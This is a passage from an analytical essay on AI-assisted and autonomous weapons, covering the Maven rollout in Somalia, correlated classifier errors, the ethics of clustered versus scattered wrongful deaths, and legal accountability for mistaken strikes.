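Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) went further by asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen picture and asked why they had chosen it, but in some trials he used a conjuring trick to hand them the other picture. People noticed in only about a quarter of these trials. In the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected,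 sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the wrong picture had, such as earrings. Their explanations were about as detailed and confident as the ones they gave for their real choices.

These were quick choices with nothing at stake, and a soldier deciding whether to kill someone presumably pays more attention. Critics of Nisbett and Wilson have also pointed out that people are better at reporting what they noticed and believed than what influenced them. A gunner who says "I saw a long tube on the roof" is probably right about that, even if he doesn't realize that yesterday's ambush made him quicker to fire. An officer can use his report to warn other gunners about tubes on roofs.

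Under stress, people can misreport even what they saw. The Vincennes crew members who remembered a diving aircraft were apparently sincere, and investigators knew they were wrong only because the ship's systems had recorded the encounter. Without that recording, the Navy would have had a consistent, understandable and false account of an F-14.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

An Airwars analysis of Somalia, published in November 2026, allows a partial check of whether adding AI to human targeting work helps. According to Manson's reporting, the US military introduced Project Maven's image-recognition software there in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses that date as the dividing line, and Airwars compared the two years before it with the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold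 Rise* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect deadlier strikes. The difference in the last row, between about 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five), could easily be due to chance because the numbers are so small.

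The rules for strikes also changed in 2017. The Trump administration declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where commanders no longer needed near certainty that a strike would spare civilians. Lower-ranking officers could approve attacks, and the military relied more on contractors. According to The Nation, US forces could now attack anyone they deemed a member of the militant group Al Shabab, whether or not the person posed a threat to the United States. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. Some took effect months before Maven arrived, so looser rules also applied during part of the earlier period.

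Airwars could not separate these causes, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The counts also include civilians who died near a correctly identified target. Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but they also provide little evidence that Maven made targeting less accurate. Faster targeting may have contributed to the larger number of strikes, since finding more targets was one of Maven's purposes.

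Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which the software may have worked as intended. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, people misjudged who was in a vehicle that the software had correctly detected.

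### Human and machine errors compared

Soldiers and machines both make errors with shared causes, but copies of a classifier share more of them. Soldiers mostly share the information they were given before they looked, such as "a white Corolla" or "this is a Guard Corps base". They still perceive things differently from one another, and on the test pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, people's errors overlapped far less than those of two similar models. Copies of a classifier also process images in the same way, and an army may give them the same faulty database that misled its soldiers. A critic can fairly claim that machines' errors are more correlated than soldiers' errors, but not that soldiers' errors are uncorrelated. Even a weak correlation matters over many engagements, and nobody seems to have measured it for soldiers.

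Human errors are easier to understand, at least afterward. Investigators could reconstruct what the crews over Kunduz and the analysts watching Kabul had believed, and most readers can follow it. But the errors were not necessarily foreseen, and the people who made them can't reliably say what caused them. Engineers can't ask a classifier to explain an error, but they can run it again on the same image, change one detail and see whether the score falls. Nobody can rerun the seven minutes on the Vincennes without the false report of an F-14. Engineers can run this test only if the images survive, and a drone that explodes on impact may leave none.

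Human misperceptions usually spread more slowly than software errors. The misperception aboard the Vincennes spread through the control room in minutes but not beyond the ship, whereas a bad software update can reach a whole fleet overnight. Decision-support systems are narrowing this difference, because a wrong record does more harm when an army acts on its records faster. If one record in 200 were as outdated as the one for Minab, an army that struck 20 sites a day from its database would hit a wrong site about every ten days. An army that struck 1,000 a day would hit about five wrong sites a day.

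Neither kind of error is reliably easier to correct. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian harm, with new staff and a center to train commanders. Within four years most of those staff were gone. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that after Minab, Palantir added checks for inconsistent intelligence, and Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Palantir's checks have reportedly caught some anomalies. A software check stays in place when staff leave, but people can come to trust it too much, as Bloomberg's sources said had happened with Maven. An analyst had noticed changes at the Minab compound seven years before the strike, and updating its label would have corrected the error for every user at once.

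## Whether clustered wrongful killings are worse than scattered ones

Copies of a classifier share more errors than soldiers do, so a fleet of autonomous weapons would probably kill civilians by mistake in larger clusters than an army does. To see whether clustering itself makes killings worse, imagine two forces that each encounter 1,000 civilians and must decide whether to fire on each one. The soldiers in one force err independently, with a 1 percent chance of killing each civilian. The drones in the other all run the same software, which has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that makes them kill all 1,000 civilians. Without the flaw, they kill none.

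| | Soldiers | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful deaths | 10 | 10 |
| Risk to each civilian | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that nobody dies | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that more than 100 die | practically zero | 1% |

The contrast is less extreme in real forces, because soldiers share some errors and drones rarely all meet the same conditions. But if clustering matters morally, it should matter here.

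### Counting only expected deaths

For someone who counts only expected deaths, the two forces are equally bad. Each victim of the flaw loses as much as each victim of a soldier's mistake, and a death is no worse because other people died from the same cause.

Anyone who prefers the soldiers has to say how many additional deaths they would accept for that preference. Suppose a commander scores outcomes by raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.1, so that 1,000 deaths together are about twice as bad as 1,000 deaths on separate occasions. The drones' disaster scores 1,995, so a 1 percent chance of it scores about 20, the same as 15 certain deaths. This commander would accept soldiers who kill about 15 people to avoid drones that kill 10 on average, and the families of the additional victims could reasonably ask what justified those deaths.

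A defender of the soldiers might reply that averages describe the long run, while a country may fight only one such war. Even over 100 wars, the drones would have a 37 percent chance of never failing and a 26 percent chance of failing at least twice. This makes their toll hard to predict, which is a problem for whoever plans hospitals and evacuations. But being harder to predict doesn't show that the toll is worse.

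### Aversion to catastrophe

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same average. A distribution becomes more catastrophic when probability moves toward the extremes without changing the average. By this definition, a risk that many people share is more catastrophic than separate risks of the same size, so someone averse to catastrophe would choose the soldiers.

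The legal scholar Cass Sunstein supports this attitude with three imaginary environmental problems, which Rheinberger and Treich recount. One is certain to kill 200 people, another has a 50 percent chance of killing 400, and the third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Each kills 200 people on average, but Sunstein would give priority to the third. He argues that losing about two-thirds of the US population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people.

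His argument is convincing for 200 million deaths because a society might not survive them. The US president and vice president travel separately for a similar reason, since the government needs at least one of them alive. The argument is much weaker for 1,000 deaths in a large country.

The economist Thomas Schelling described a case in which clustering seems better. If a family of four must fly and one of four planes is defective, he thought they should all take the same plane. Each person's risk is the same either way, but if they fly together, almost certainly no one will survive to grieve for the others. These examples suggest that how bad clustering is depends on how it affects the people left alive.

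Of the 19 survey results on clustered deaths that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show a preference for the more catastrophic option, three show an aversion to it and three are mixed. In the best-known study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between the certain loss of 400 lives out of 600 and a gamble with a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. Seventy-eight percent chose the gamble, but when the researchers described the same options in terms of lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain outcome.

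*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) did find aversion to multiple deaths. Most people chose the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of *N* over independent risks of 1/*N* for everyone, which also kill one person on average but could kill several.

These choices were all hypothetical, and a majority can't settle a moral question. Still, a critic of autonomous weapons can't treat it as common sense that clustered deaths are worse. Many people seem drawn to the chance that nobody will die, which is 99 percent with the drones.

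### Keeney's result about equal risk

Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that aversion to catastrophe conflicts with a preference for spreading risk equally. For example, suppose two people, Ann and Bob, face independent risks of death that must add up to 20 percentage points.

| | Ann bears all the risk | Each bears 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 80% | 81% |
| One dies | 20% | 18% |
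| Both die | 0% | 1% |

The average is 0.2 deaths either way. Dividing the risk is fairer, but it creates a chance that both people will die. That chance is the product of their two risks, which for a fixed total is largest when the risks are equal. So if people judge outcomes only by the number of deaths, those who prefer the equal division must prefer a wider spread in the number of deaths, while those averse to catastrophe must put all the risk on Ann.

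Keeney assumed that the risks were independent, so his result is less of a problem than it seems for critics who want a weapon to be both fair to civilians and unlikely to cause a massacre. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) points out this assumption before extending his result to correlated risks. If a shared flaw means that Ann and Bob either both die or both survive, each can have a 10 percent risk of death while the chance that both die is also 10 percent. Making their risks independent reduces the chance that both die to 1 percent without changing either person's risk.

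In the comparison between soldiers and drones, every civilian faces a 1 percent risk from either force, so fairness between civilians gives no reason to prefer the drones. An army that could make its drones fail independently of one another would make a massacre less likely without treating any civilian less fairly. Keeney's conflict arises only when making a massacre less likely means shifting risk from some people to others.

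### What each civilian could object to

Contractualists think that adding up deaths is the wrong way to decide. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's well-known version, an action is right if it can be justified to each person it affects. To choose between two policies, one compares the strongest complaint any individual has against each. What counts as a person's complaint is less clear when nobody knows who will be harmed.

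Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, bases each person's complaint on the risk they face beforehand. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one paralyzed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about 1,000 will die.

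Frick would choose the riskier vaccine. If full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralyzed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0, then the riskier vaccine is worth 9.99 to her (0.999 × 10), so anyone who cared only about her would choose it. The same is true of every other child, so the choice can be justified to each of them, including those who die.

In Frick's example, the failures are independent, but the argument doesn't seem to depend on this. If the riskier vaccine instead had a 0.1 percent chance of failing for all million children at once, it would still be worth 9.99 to each child. By the same reasoning, no civilian has a stronger complaint against the drones than against the soldiers.

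Frick thinks morality involves more than individual complaints. In another of his examples, rescuers can save a trapped miner, Jones, or spend the money on reducing the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3 percent to 1 percent. Frick would rescue Jones, although the safety work would save two lives on average. But he accepts that if there were enough other miners, the rescuers should let Jones die, because saving him would lead to a much greater loss of life. Rüger objects that if this principle about greater loss of life is added whenever the theory gives the wrong answer, the theory contributes little. In any case, the principle doesn't count against the drones, since the expected loss of life is the same for both forces.

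Other contractualists look at the outcome instead of each person's prospects. If someone is almost certain to die, they count that as a full-strength complaint against the policy, even though nobody knows who the victim will be. This view favors the drones, because the soldiers will almost certainly kill somebody, while the drones probably won't kill anyone, and many versions of the view give little weight to a harm that probably won't happen to anyone. Jay Zameska gives a related reason to treat policies with equal expected deaths differently, which is that complaints we know some actual person will have should take priority.

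Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, describes a problem with both approaches. He imagines a choice between saving 100 Texans from certain death and removing a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will die. Protecting the New Yorkers saves 800 people on average, yet the usual versions of both approaches imply that one should save the Texans. Francis thinks this is a mistake, and that a small risk of death for many people can outweigh certain death for a few.

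Francis also argues that looking at outcomes fails to treat people as individuals. Suppose 99 million people, including Bill, each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket dies. On the outcome view, stopping this lottery is more important than preventing any number of broken fingers, because someone will almost certainly die. But if only Bill holds a ticket, the same view implies that preventing the broken fingers is more important. Bill's risk is the same in both lotteries, so Francis objects that the weight of Bill's claim should not depend on how many others are in danger.

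The same objection applies to the two forces. A civilian facing one soldier has a 1 percent risk of death, and the possibility that other soldiers might make unrelated mistakes elsewhere shouldn't strengthen her complaint. None of these forms of contractualism implies that the drones are worse.

### When a flaw falls on one group

Contractualism does give critics a good argument if a flaw endangers some people much more than others. Suppose two weapons each kill an average of 10 people out of 10,000. The first exposes everyone to a 0.1 percent risk of death. The second mistakes long metal pipes for mortars, so it exposes 200 pipe-carrying farmers to a 5 percent risk and everyone else to none. On Frick's view, each farmer's complaint against the second weapon is 50 times as strong as anyone's complaint against the first.

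Machine-learning systems outside war have made errors that mainly affected one group. Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* cites an Amazon hiring tool that systematically marked women down and Google software that labeled Black people as gorillas. The essay predicts that autonomous weapons, too, will "err in bulk".

But unequal risk is a different problem from clustered deaths, since the weapon might kill the farmers one at a time over several years. If its errors are independent, its death toll varies slightly less than that of the weapon that endangers everyone equally, as we would expect from Keeney's result. Soldiers also endanger some groups more than others, as they did when searching for a white Corolla in Kabul. To show that a weapon is worse in this respect, a critic would need to compare the risk each force poses to the people it endangers most.

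Another of Frick's vaccines saves every child except 1,000 with a known genetic trait. He rejects it in favor of the one that paralyzes a leg, because the children with the trait would certainly die. If nobody knows who has the trait and finding out would be very expensive, he thinks doctors may use the vaccine. They could truthfully tell each child that, given what they could be expected to spend on tests, the vaccine was very likely to help.

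That excuse is weak for an army that has not checked its weapon for such a flaw. Engineers can test for it by showing the classifier images of the same farmer with and without a pipe. The test costs little compared with a fleet of drones, so nobody can honestly tell the farmers that it was too expensive.

Rüger doubts that ignorance should make such a large moral difference. He imagines 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will either kill the one person whose box is not bulletproof or shoot at the other 25, whose boxes will crack and permanently disfigure them. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her.

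Now suppose the boxes are opaque. If a disfigured life is worth 9.5 out of 10, each hostage's prospects are worth 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. By Frick's reasoning, we should therefore let the person in the weak box die. Rüger thinks hiding her face can't justify this. A flaw in a weapon's software is similar, because it endangers people who carry pipes whether or not any engineer has discovered it.

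### Deaths after the first warning

A mistaken killing by one copy of a weapon is evidence that the other copies are more likely to err too. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.1, one error makes another about eleven times as likely, while an independent mistake by one soldier doesn't change the chance that the next soldier will make one. A commander therefore has a much stronger reason to stop the other drones after one drone's mistake than to recall every soldier after one soldier's mistake.

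In the example of the fleet that mistakes wet tarpaulins for missile launchers, the drones attack ten trucks an hour. If the commander gets a reliable report after one hour but lets the drones continue for four more, about 40 of the 50 wrongful attacks happen after the warning. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The later attacks reflect worse on the commander than the first ten, but how much blame she deserves depends on what she understood and could have done.

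This reason applies only to clusters that develop slowly enough for someone to intervene. If all the drones fail within a minute, there is no useful warning before any of the deaths. Repeated human errors can also be a warning. Suppose soldiers at different checkpoints keep shooting drivers who misunderstand the same hand signal. An army that leaves the signal unchanged for five years has ignored far more warning than a commander who takes an hour to stop her drones.

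Notice of an error also affects the blame for a death more than how bad the death is. Someone killed in the fifth hour loses no more than someone killed in the first, but the later deaths were easier to prevent. This is a strong reason to require a reliable way of stopping the fleet.

### Destroyed communities and wider wars

A town of 3,000 people that loses 1,000 of them in a morning may lose most of its nurses and teachers and have too few farmers left to bring in the harvest. The survivors can't easily turn to their neighbors for help, because the neighbors have been killed or are grieving too. If the 1,000 deaths had been spread across a large country, most of the victims' communities could have carried on.

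Foreign governments may also react differently to clustered killings. They can treat a few separate killings as accidents, but 1,000 deaths in one morning look deliberate. An enemy under attack has little time to find out whether a software error was the cause, and if it retaliates, more people will die.

Someone who counts only expected deaths can accept this objection without any special aversion to catastrophe, as long as the estimate includes later deaths. Suppose the drones' disaster would lead to another 500 deaths through retaliation and the collapse of local services. That would raise the drones' average toll from 10 to 15, making the soldiers the better choice.

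The number of later deaths to include is very uncertain. About two weeks after the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. This case shows that a mass killing doesn't always lead to escalation, though it can't show what would happen after another one. Scattered killings can also prolong a war if they lead people to join the other side.

Deaths caused by a shared flaw can be spread over a wide area. The drones that misread wet tarpaulins might kill drivers across several provinces, so that no single community loses many people. But one human mistake can devastate a community, as the strike on the school in Minab did. An army worried about many deaths in one community would need to limit how many people one error can kill in one place, whether a human or a machine makes it.

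### Whether clustered errors are easier to repair

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that if 1,000 people are wrongly killed in one morning, journalists and investigators will look into it, and the army will be under pressure to find the flaw. Ten scattered deaths a year may produce ten separate reports that nobody compares. Errors that an army doesn't recognize, like the misidentifications that Khan's investigation uncovered, can continue for decades.

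How many lives repair saves depends on how soon the disaster comes. Suppose a human habit kills 10 people a year for 20 years, for a total of 200. A software flaw with a 1 percent chance each year of killing 1,000 people also kills an average of 10 a year until it is repaired. If the army repairs it permanently after the first disaster, the average toll over 20 years is still about 182, because the flaw will probably not cause a disaster in that time, leaving the army with no occasion to repair it. With the same repair policy, a flaw with a 10 percent chance each year of killing 100 people would kill about 88 on average, because the army is likely to discover it early.

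The reply is therefore strongest for moderately frequent failures and weakest for the rare disasters that most worry critics. It also depends on the army noticing that the deaths have a common cause. If they happen in many places, the army could record them as unrelated accidents.

### Why the proportionality test misses the risk

The law of war's rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Commanders apply this rule to one attack at a time. Suppose each drone attack has a 1 percent chance of killing a civilian and a good chance of destroying a tank. Each attack would probably pass the test whether the drones tend to fail separately or together, because examining a single attack doesn't show how failures are correlated across attacks.

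Treating the whole operation as a single attack doesn't solve the problem. When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I, for example, it declared that it would judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole. But if a commander combines 1,000 similar attacks, the average number of civilian deaths and the military advantage both grow about a thousandfold, so the balance between them stays the same at any level of correlation.

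An everyday reading of "expected" could even make the drones look better. A commander who sends the soldiers should expect about ten civilian deaths. A commander who sends the drones can say she expects none, because there is a 99 percent chance that nothing will go wrong.

Proportionality is also a poor test for misidentification, because it mainly concerns civilians harmed in an attack on a lawful target. When a weapon mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the farmer is the target, so the duties of distinction and precautions in attack are more relevant. But commanders normally apply those duties to individual attacks too, as they do with proportionality.

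The people who decide how many copies of a model to deploy are better placed to consider the risk from the whole fleet. An Article 36 review happens at about the right time, but if the relevant law applies only to individual attacks, a weapon can pass even though a single flaw could cause a massacre. A state could adopt its own stricter rule, such as a limit on how many drones with the same software may search for targets at once.

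## Who can be blamed for an error nobody could predict

A soldier who kills civilians by honest mistake has usually committed no war crime, because criminal guilt depends mainly on what a person knew and intended. When an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, the people who built, tested, bought or launched it may not have expected that particular error, but they all knew that a trained classifier would eventually make some mistake of this kind. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether that knowledge is enough to blame them.

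### How the law treats a mistaken attack

Two articles of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, set the main rules. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or knows that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses her only if, because of it, she lacked the state of mind the crime requires. The crime of attacking civilians requires intentionally directing an attack at them, so an officer who attacks a civilian bus because he sincerely believes it is a troop carrier isn't guilty of it.

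In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller describes a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he believes it is a tank, and another who kills a small child because he mistakes her stuffed animal for a grenade. Heller says that neither could be convicted of a war crime as long as his belief was honest, even if it was grossly negligent.

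Many national legal systems excuse a mistake only if it was reasonable as well as honest. The law of war also takes reasonableness into account, since it requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify their targets. An officer who doesn't bother to look through her binoculars may therefore violate the law of war, even if she doesn't commit a war crime. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, stresses that many violations of the law of war are not war crimes.

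In January 2020, an Iranian air defense officer shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran, apparently believing it was an American cruise missile. On the blog EJIL: Talk! that month, the law professor Marko Milanovic asked whether international law has consistent and fair rules for such mistakes. The rules for states differ from those for individuals. *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, a legal guide from the NATO-accredited research center CCDCOE, cites Milanovic's argument for an "objectivist" approach, in which a mistaken belief doesn't excuse a state. According to the guide, few writers think a mistake of fact can excuse a state's wrongful act.

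The US strike on the school in Minab raises the same legal question. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, thinks the strike breached the bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects. He would call it a war crime only if the attackers intentionally directed it at civilians with the required knowledge. Milanovic focuses on whether the mistake was reasonable. According to *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), he points out that journalists recognized the building as civilian using only open sources, which suggests the military could have too.

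### The dispute over recklessness

A person is reckless if she knows about an unjustified risk and takes it anyway, and negligent if she should have known about it but didn't. This distinction matters for autonomous weapons because anyone who launches one knows it might make an error.

Heller reads the Rome Statute as ruling out convictions based on recklessness for most defendants, but notes that customary international law, which develops from what states do and accept as binding, sometimes allows them. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, holding that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes attacking them recklessly but not negligently. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, find that several international courts have accepted recklessness as grounds for conviction, though not entirely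 consistently. Under that standard, some strikes that governments have called mistakes would be crimes.

*AI, international law, and the Minab test* (2026) takes the narrower view that targeting errors are not war crimes, because international criminal law doesn't punish negligence in this context. But the paper adds that deliberately using a system with known flaws could imply indirect intent to target civilians. The two sides are therefore closest to agreeing about a commander who knows her weapon is unreliable, which is the case that matters most here.

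A court can also infer what someone knew from how obvious the truth was. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal scholar Marta Bo explains that failing to take precautions isn't itself a war crime, but a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. This reasoning applies well to the Minab strike, where satellite images showed a playground. It is much less useful for an alien error, because the scene may contain nothing that would have warned a person.

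National law can punish carelessness that no international court would treat as a war crime. *Minab revisited* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2026) quotes Joseph Orenstein, who points to Article 92 of the US military's criminal code. Under that article, a prosecutor has to prove only that a service member had a duty and culpably neglected it. After the Kunduz hospital attack, the United States disciplined 16 service members while concluding that nobody had committed a war crime.

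### Foreseeable under which description

Suppose an autonomous drone searching a road for rocket launchers attacks a white minibus and kills the driver and four passengers. Investigators find that a row of poplars had cast striped shadows across the roof, and that the stripes raised the score for "rocket launcher" to 0.97. No test picture showed a vehicle in striped shade, and no person would have made the mistake. Whether anyone could have foreseen the attack depends on how we describe it:

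| Description of the event | Who could have foreseen it |
|---|---|
| Poplar shadows on a white minibus produce a score of 0.97 for "rocket launcher" | Nobody |
| An odd pattern of light makes a civilian vehicle look military to the classifier | An engineer who knew about learned shortcuts |
| The weapon attacks a civilian vehicle | Anyone who had read the test results |

All three descriptions are true. The drone's manufacturer would naturally prefer the most specific one, and the victims' families the most general.

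Some unforeseen error can be likely even when each specific error is very unlikely. Suppose there are 2,000 strange scenes that the classifier would misidentify and that nobody has thought of, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring during a campaign. If they are independent, the chance that at least one will occur is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent.

Courts have long dealt with this problem in negligence cases, in which an injured person seeks compensation. The usual rule in Britain is that the type of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact way it happens need not be. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while an eight-year-old boy was playing there, causing an explosion that badly burned him. The House of Lords held that he could claim compensation, because a burn from a lamp was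 foreseeable even though the explosion was not.

By the same reasoning, blame doesn't depend on whether anyone could have predicted the effect of the poplars' shadows. Death by misidentification is a foreseeable type of harm, and the shadows are only how it happened.

But judges still have to decide whether two accidents are of the same type. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), someone knocked a cover into a bath of extremely hot liquid at a factory. Nobody knew that the heat would cause a chemical change in the cover, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a worker. Hot liquid would have burned him in a splash too, but the Court of Appeal denied him compensation because an eruption was not foreseeable, even if a splash was. A manufacturer could similarly argue that confusing two trucks of the same shape is a different type of error from reacting to shadows.

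One way to choose a description is to consider which precautions would have prevented the harm. The drone's engineers would have needed to know about striped shade to add pictures of it to the training data. But the commander could have closed the road to civilians, or used a drone that requires a person to approve each attack, without that knowledge. Since a general warning was enough to justify those precautions, the general description is the fairer one for judging whether she should have taken them.

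But foreseeing an error isn't enough for blame. Any general who sends 10,000 soldiers to war can foresee that one of them will shoot a civilian by mistake. If that made her guilty, every general who led an army to war would be a criminal. Blame must also depend on how large the risk was, what justified it and how easily she could have reduced it.

### The minibus, from commander to state

Suppose tests showed that the drone wrongly attacks 1 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it sees, and that about 300 civilian vehicles will use the road during the mission. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26 percent.

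The commander wanted to destroy rocket launchers, so on the strict reading of the Rome Statute she committed no war crime. Under a recklessness standard, she may be guilty if she knew about the 26 percent risk and had no good reason to accept it. If she could have waited until night, when only 30 civilian vehicles would pass, the risk would have been 3 percent. A prosecutor could make a strong case from those two percentages without mentioning shadows. If nobody had told her the error rate, she was at most negligent for not asking.

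The developer is hard to blame for selling a weapon with an accurately reported error rate. It would be easier to blame if its engineers had known that stripes fooled the classifier and had hidden this. In a similar case Heller discusses, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of police officers. The officer who activated the weapon did not know it could make this mistake, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller thinks the programmer could be convicted of aiding and abetting a war crime, so there would be no gap in accountability.

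It would be difficult to convict the programmer of aiding a crime. Under the Rome Statute, a person who aids a crime must act for the purpose of facilitating it, and the programmer kept quiet to save a contract, not to get police officers killed. It is also unclear whose crime he aided, since the officer who activated the weapon committed none. Even if a court required only knowledge rather than purpose, this second problem might remain.

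The tester measured an error rate of 1 in 1,000. If her pictures fairly represented the road, she had told everyone roughly how often to expect errors like the minibus, though she couldn't say what would cause them. She would deserve blame if she had left out tree-lined roads to improve the result. If the army moved the weapon to a new region, the army would be mainly responsible for testing it again.

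The state knew more than any of them about the total risk. If it planned 20 such missions, its drones would encounter 6,000 civilian vehicles and wrongly attack about six. The chance that they would attack none is about 0.2 percent. The state would therefore seem to know that civilians will be attacked "in the ordinary course of events", but so would a state that sends soldiers on any long campaign. The crime also requires someone to direct an attack at civilians, which is hard to prove from a statistic.

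A state can be responsible without any individual being guilty, and Additional Protocol I requires a state to pay compensation, where appropriate, when its forces violate the protocol. Whether the state owes the families anything depends on whether the attack on the minibus was a violation. Under the objectivist approach, the state's sincere belief that its drone was attacking rocket launchers would not be an excuse. If instead a reasonable mistake made after every feasible precaution is not a violation, the families have no legal claim.

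*Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) also lists procurement officers, operators and the commander's superiors among those who might be responsible when AI leads people to strike the wrong target. Critics worry that each could pass the blame to another. Heller replies that involving more people can make accountability easier, because only one of them needs to have known enough.

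The knowledge needed to recognize a risk can also be split between people. The tester knows that the error rate is 1 in 1,000, and the commander knows that there are 300 vehicles. If no one combines the two figures, no one is aware of the 26 percent risk of at least one error, so no one has consciously accepted that risk.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. In his view, blaming the programmers is unfair if they warned the army about the weapon's limits or if it acts in ways they couldn't predict. Blaming the commander is unfair if she doesn't control which targets it chooses. The machine can't be meaningfully punished, he argued, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical,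 since fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

His argument is strongest when the error is described as specifically as possible. The commander couldn't have predicted that the drone would attack that minibus, but she could have known that it had a 26 percent chance of attacking some civilian vehicle. If she accepted that risk, it seems fair to hold her responsible for doing so.

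A defender of Sparrow can reply that this holds someone responsible for a gamble, while the families want someone to answer for the killing. A soldier who shot at the minibus would at least have looked at it and decided to fire. This difference is real, but it also applies to older weapons. An artillery officer who fires at a distant crossroads accepts a risk to whoever is there, and we hold her responsible for that choice even if she never sees them.

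### Responsibility for the tolerated level of risk

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller answer Sparrow in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) by focusing on the level of risk that people decide to tolerate rather than on individual failures. For example, if the government requires bridges to withstand any flood expected within 500 years, and a larger flood destroys one, the engineers who met the standard did nothing wrong. The government is responsible for whether the standard was good enough. Simpson and Müller think the same can be true of autonomous weapons if the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly. They conclude that there is a public responsibility to regulate how companies design and build these weapons.

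In a separate essay that Heller quotes, Müller argues that rare killings for which nobody is responsible don't by themselves justify banning a technology. He calls a principle that allows no gaps in responsibility "untenable in practice".

This seems right, but it requires somebody to have set the acceptable level of error. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, notes that states don't agree on how many errors are acceptable or even clearly understand what accuracy to require. In the minibus case, the test found an error rate of 1 in 1,000, and the army used the drone anyway. Unless an official decided that this rate was low enough, there was no decision for anyone to answer for.

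The comparison with bridges also assumes that engineers can estimate the risk. Bridge engineers have long records of floods, but a classifier's test results may be a poor guide to its error rate in scenes that nobody thought to photograph. If the true error rate on tree-lined roads is 1 in 50, an official who approved the weapon believing it was 1 in 1,000 did not knowingly accept the actual risk. She is still responsible for relying on the test, and how much blame she deserves depends on whether she had reason to doubt it.

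### Heller's comparison with soldiers

Heller accepts that no one will be criminally responsible for some errors by autonomous weapons. He replies that this is already true of many errors by soldiers, such as the attack on the ambulance. The objection would count against the weapons only if critics showed that the weapons make such errors more often than soldiers do.

The record of human targeting errors supports his starting point. Hathaway and Khan conclude that generally nobody is held responsible for mistaken strikes, and Bo agrees that courts rarely hear cases about how armies conduct attacks.

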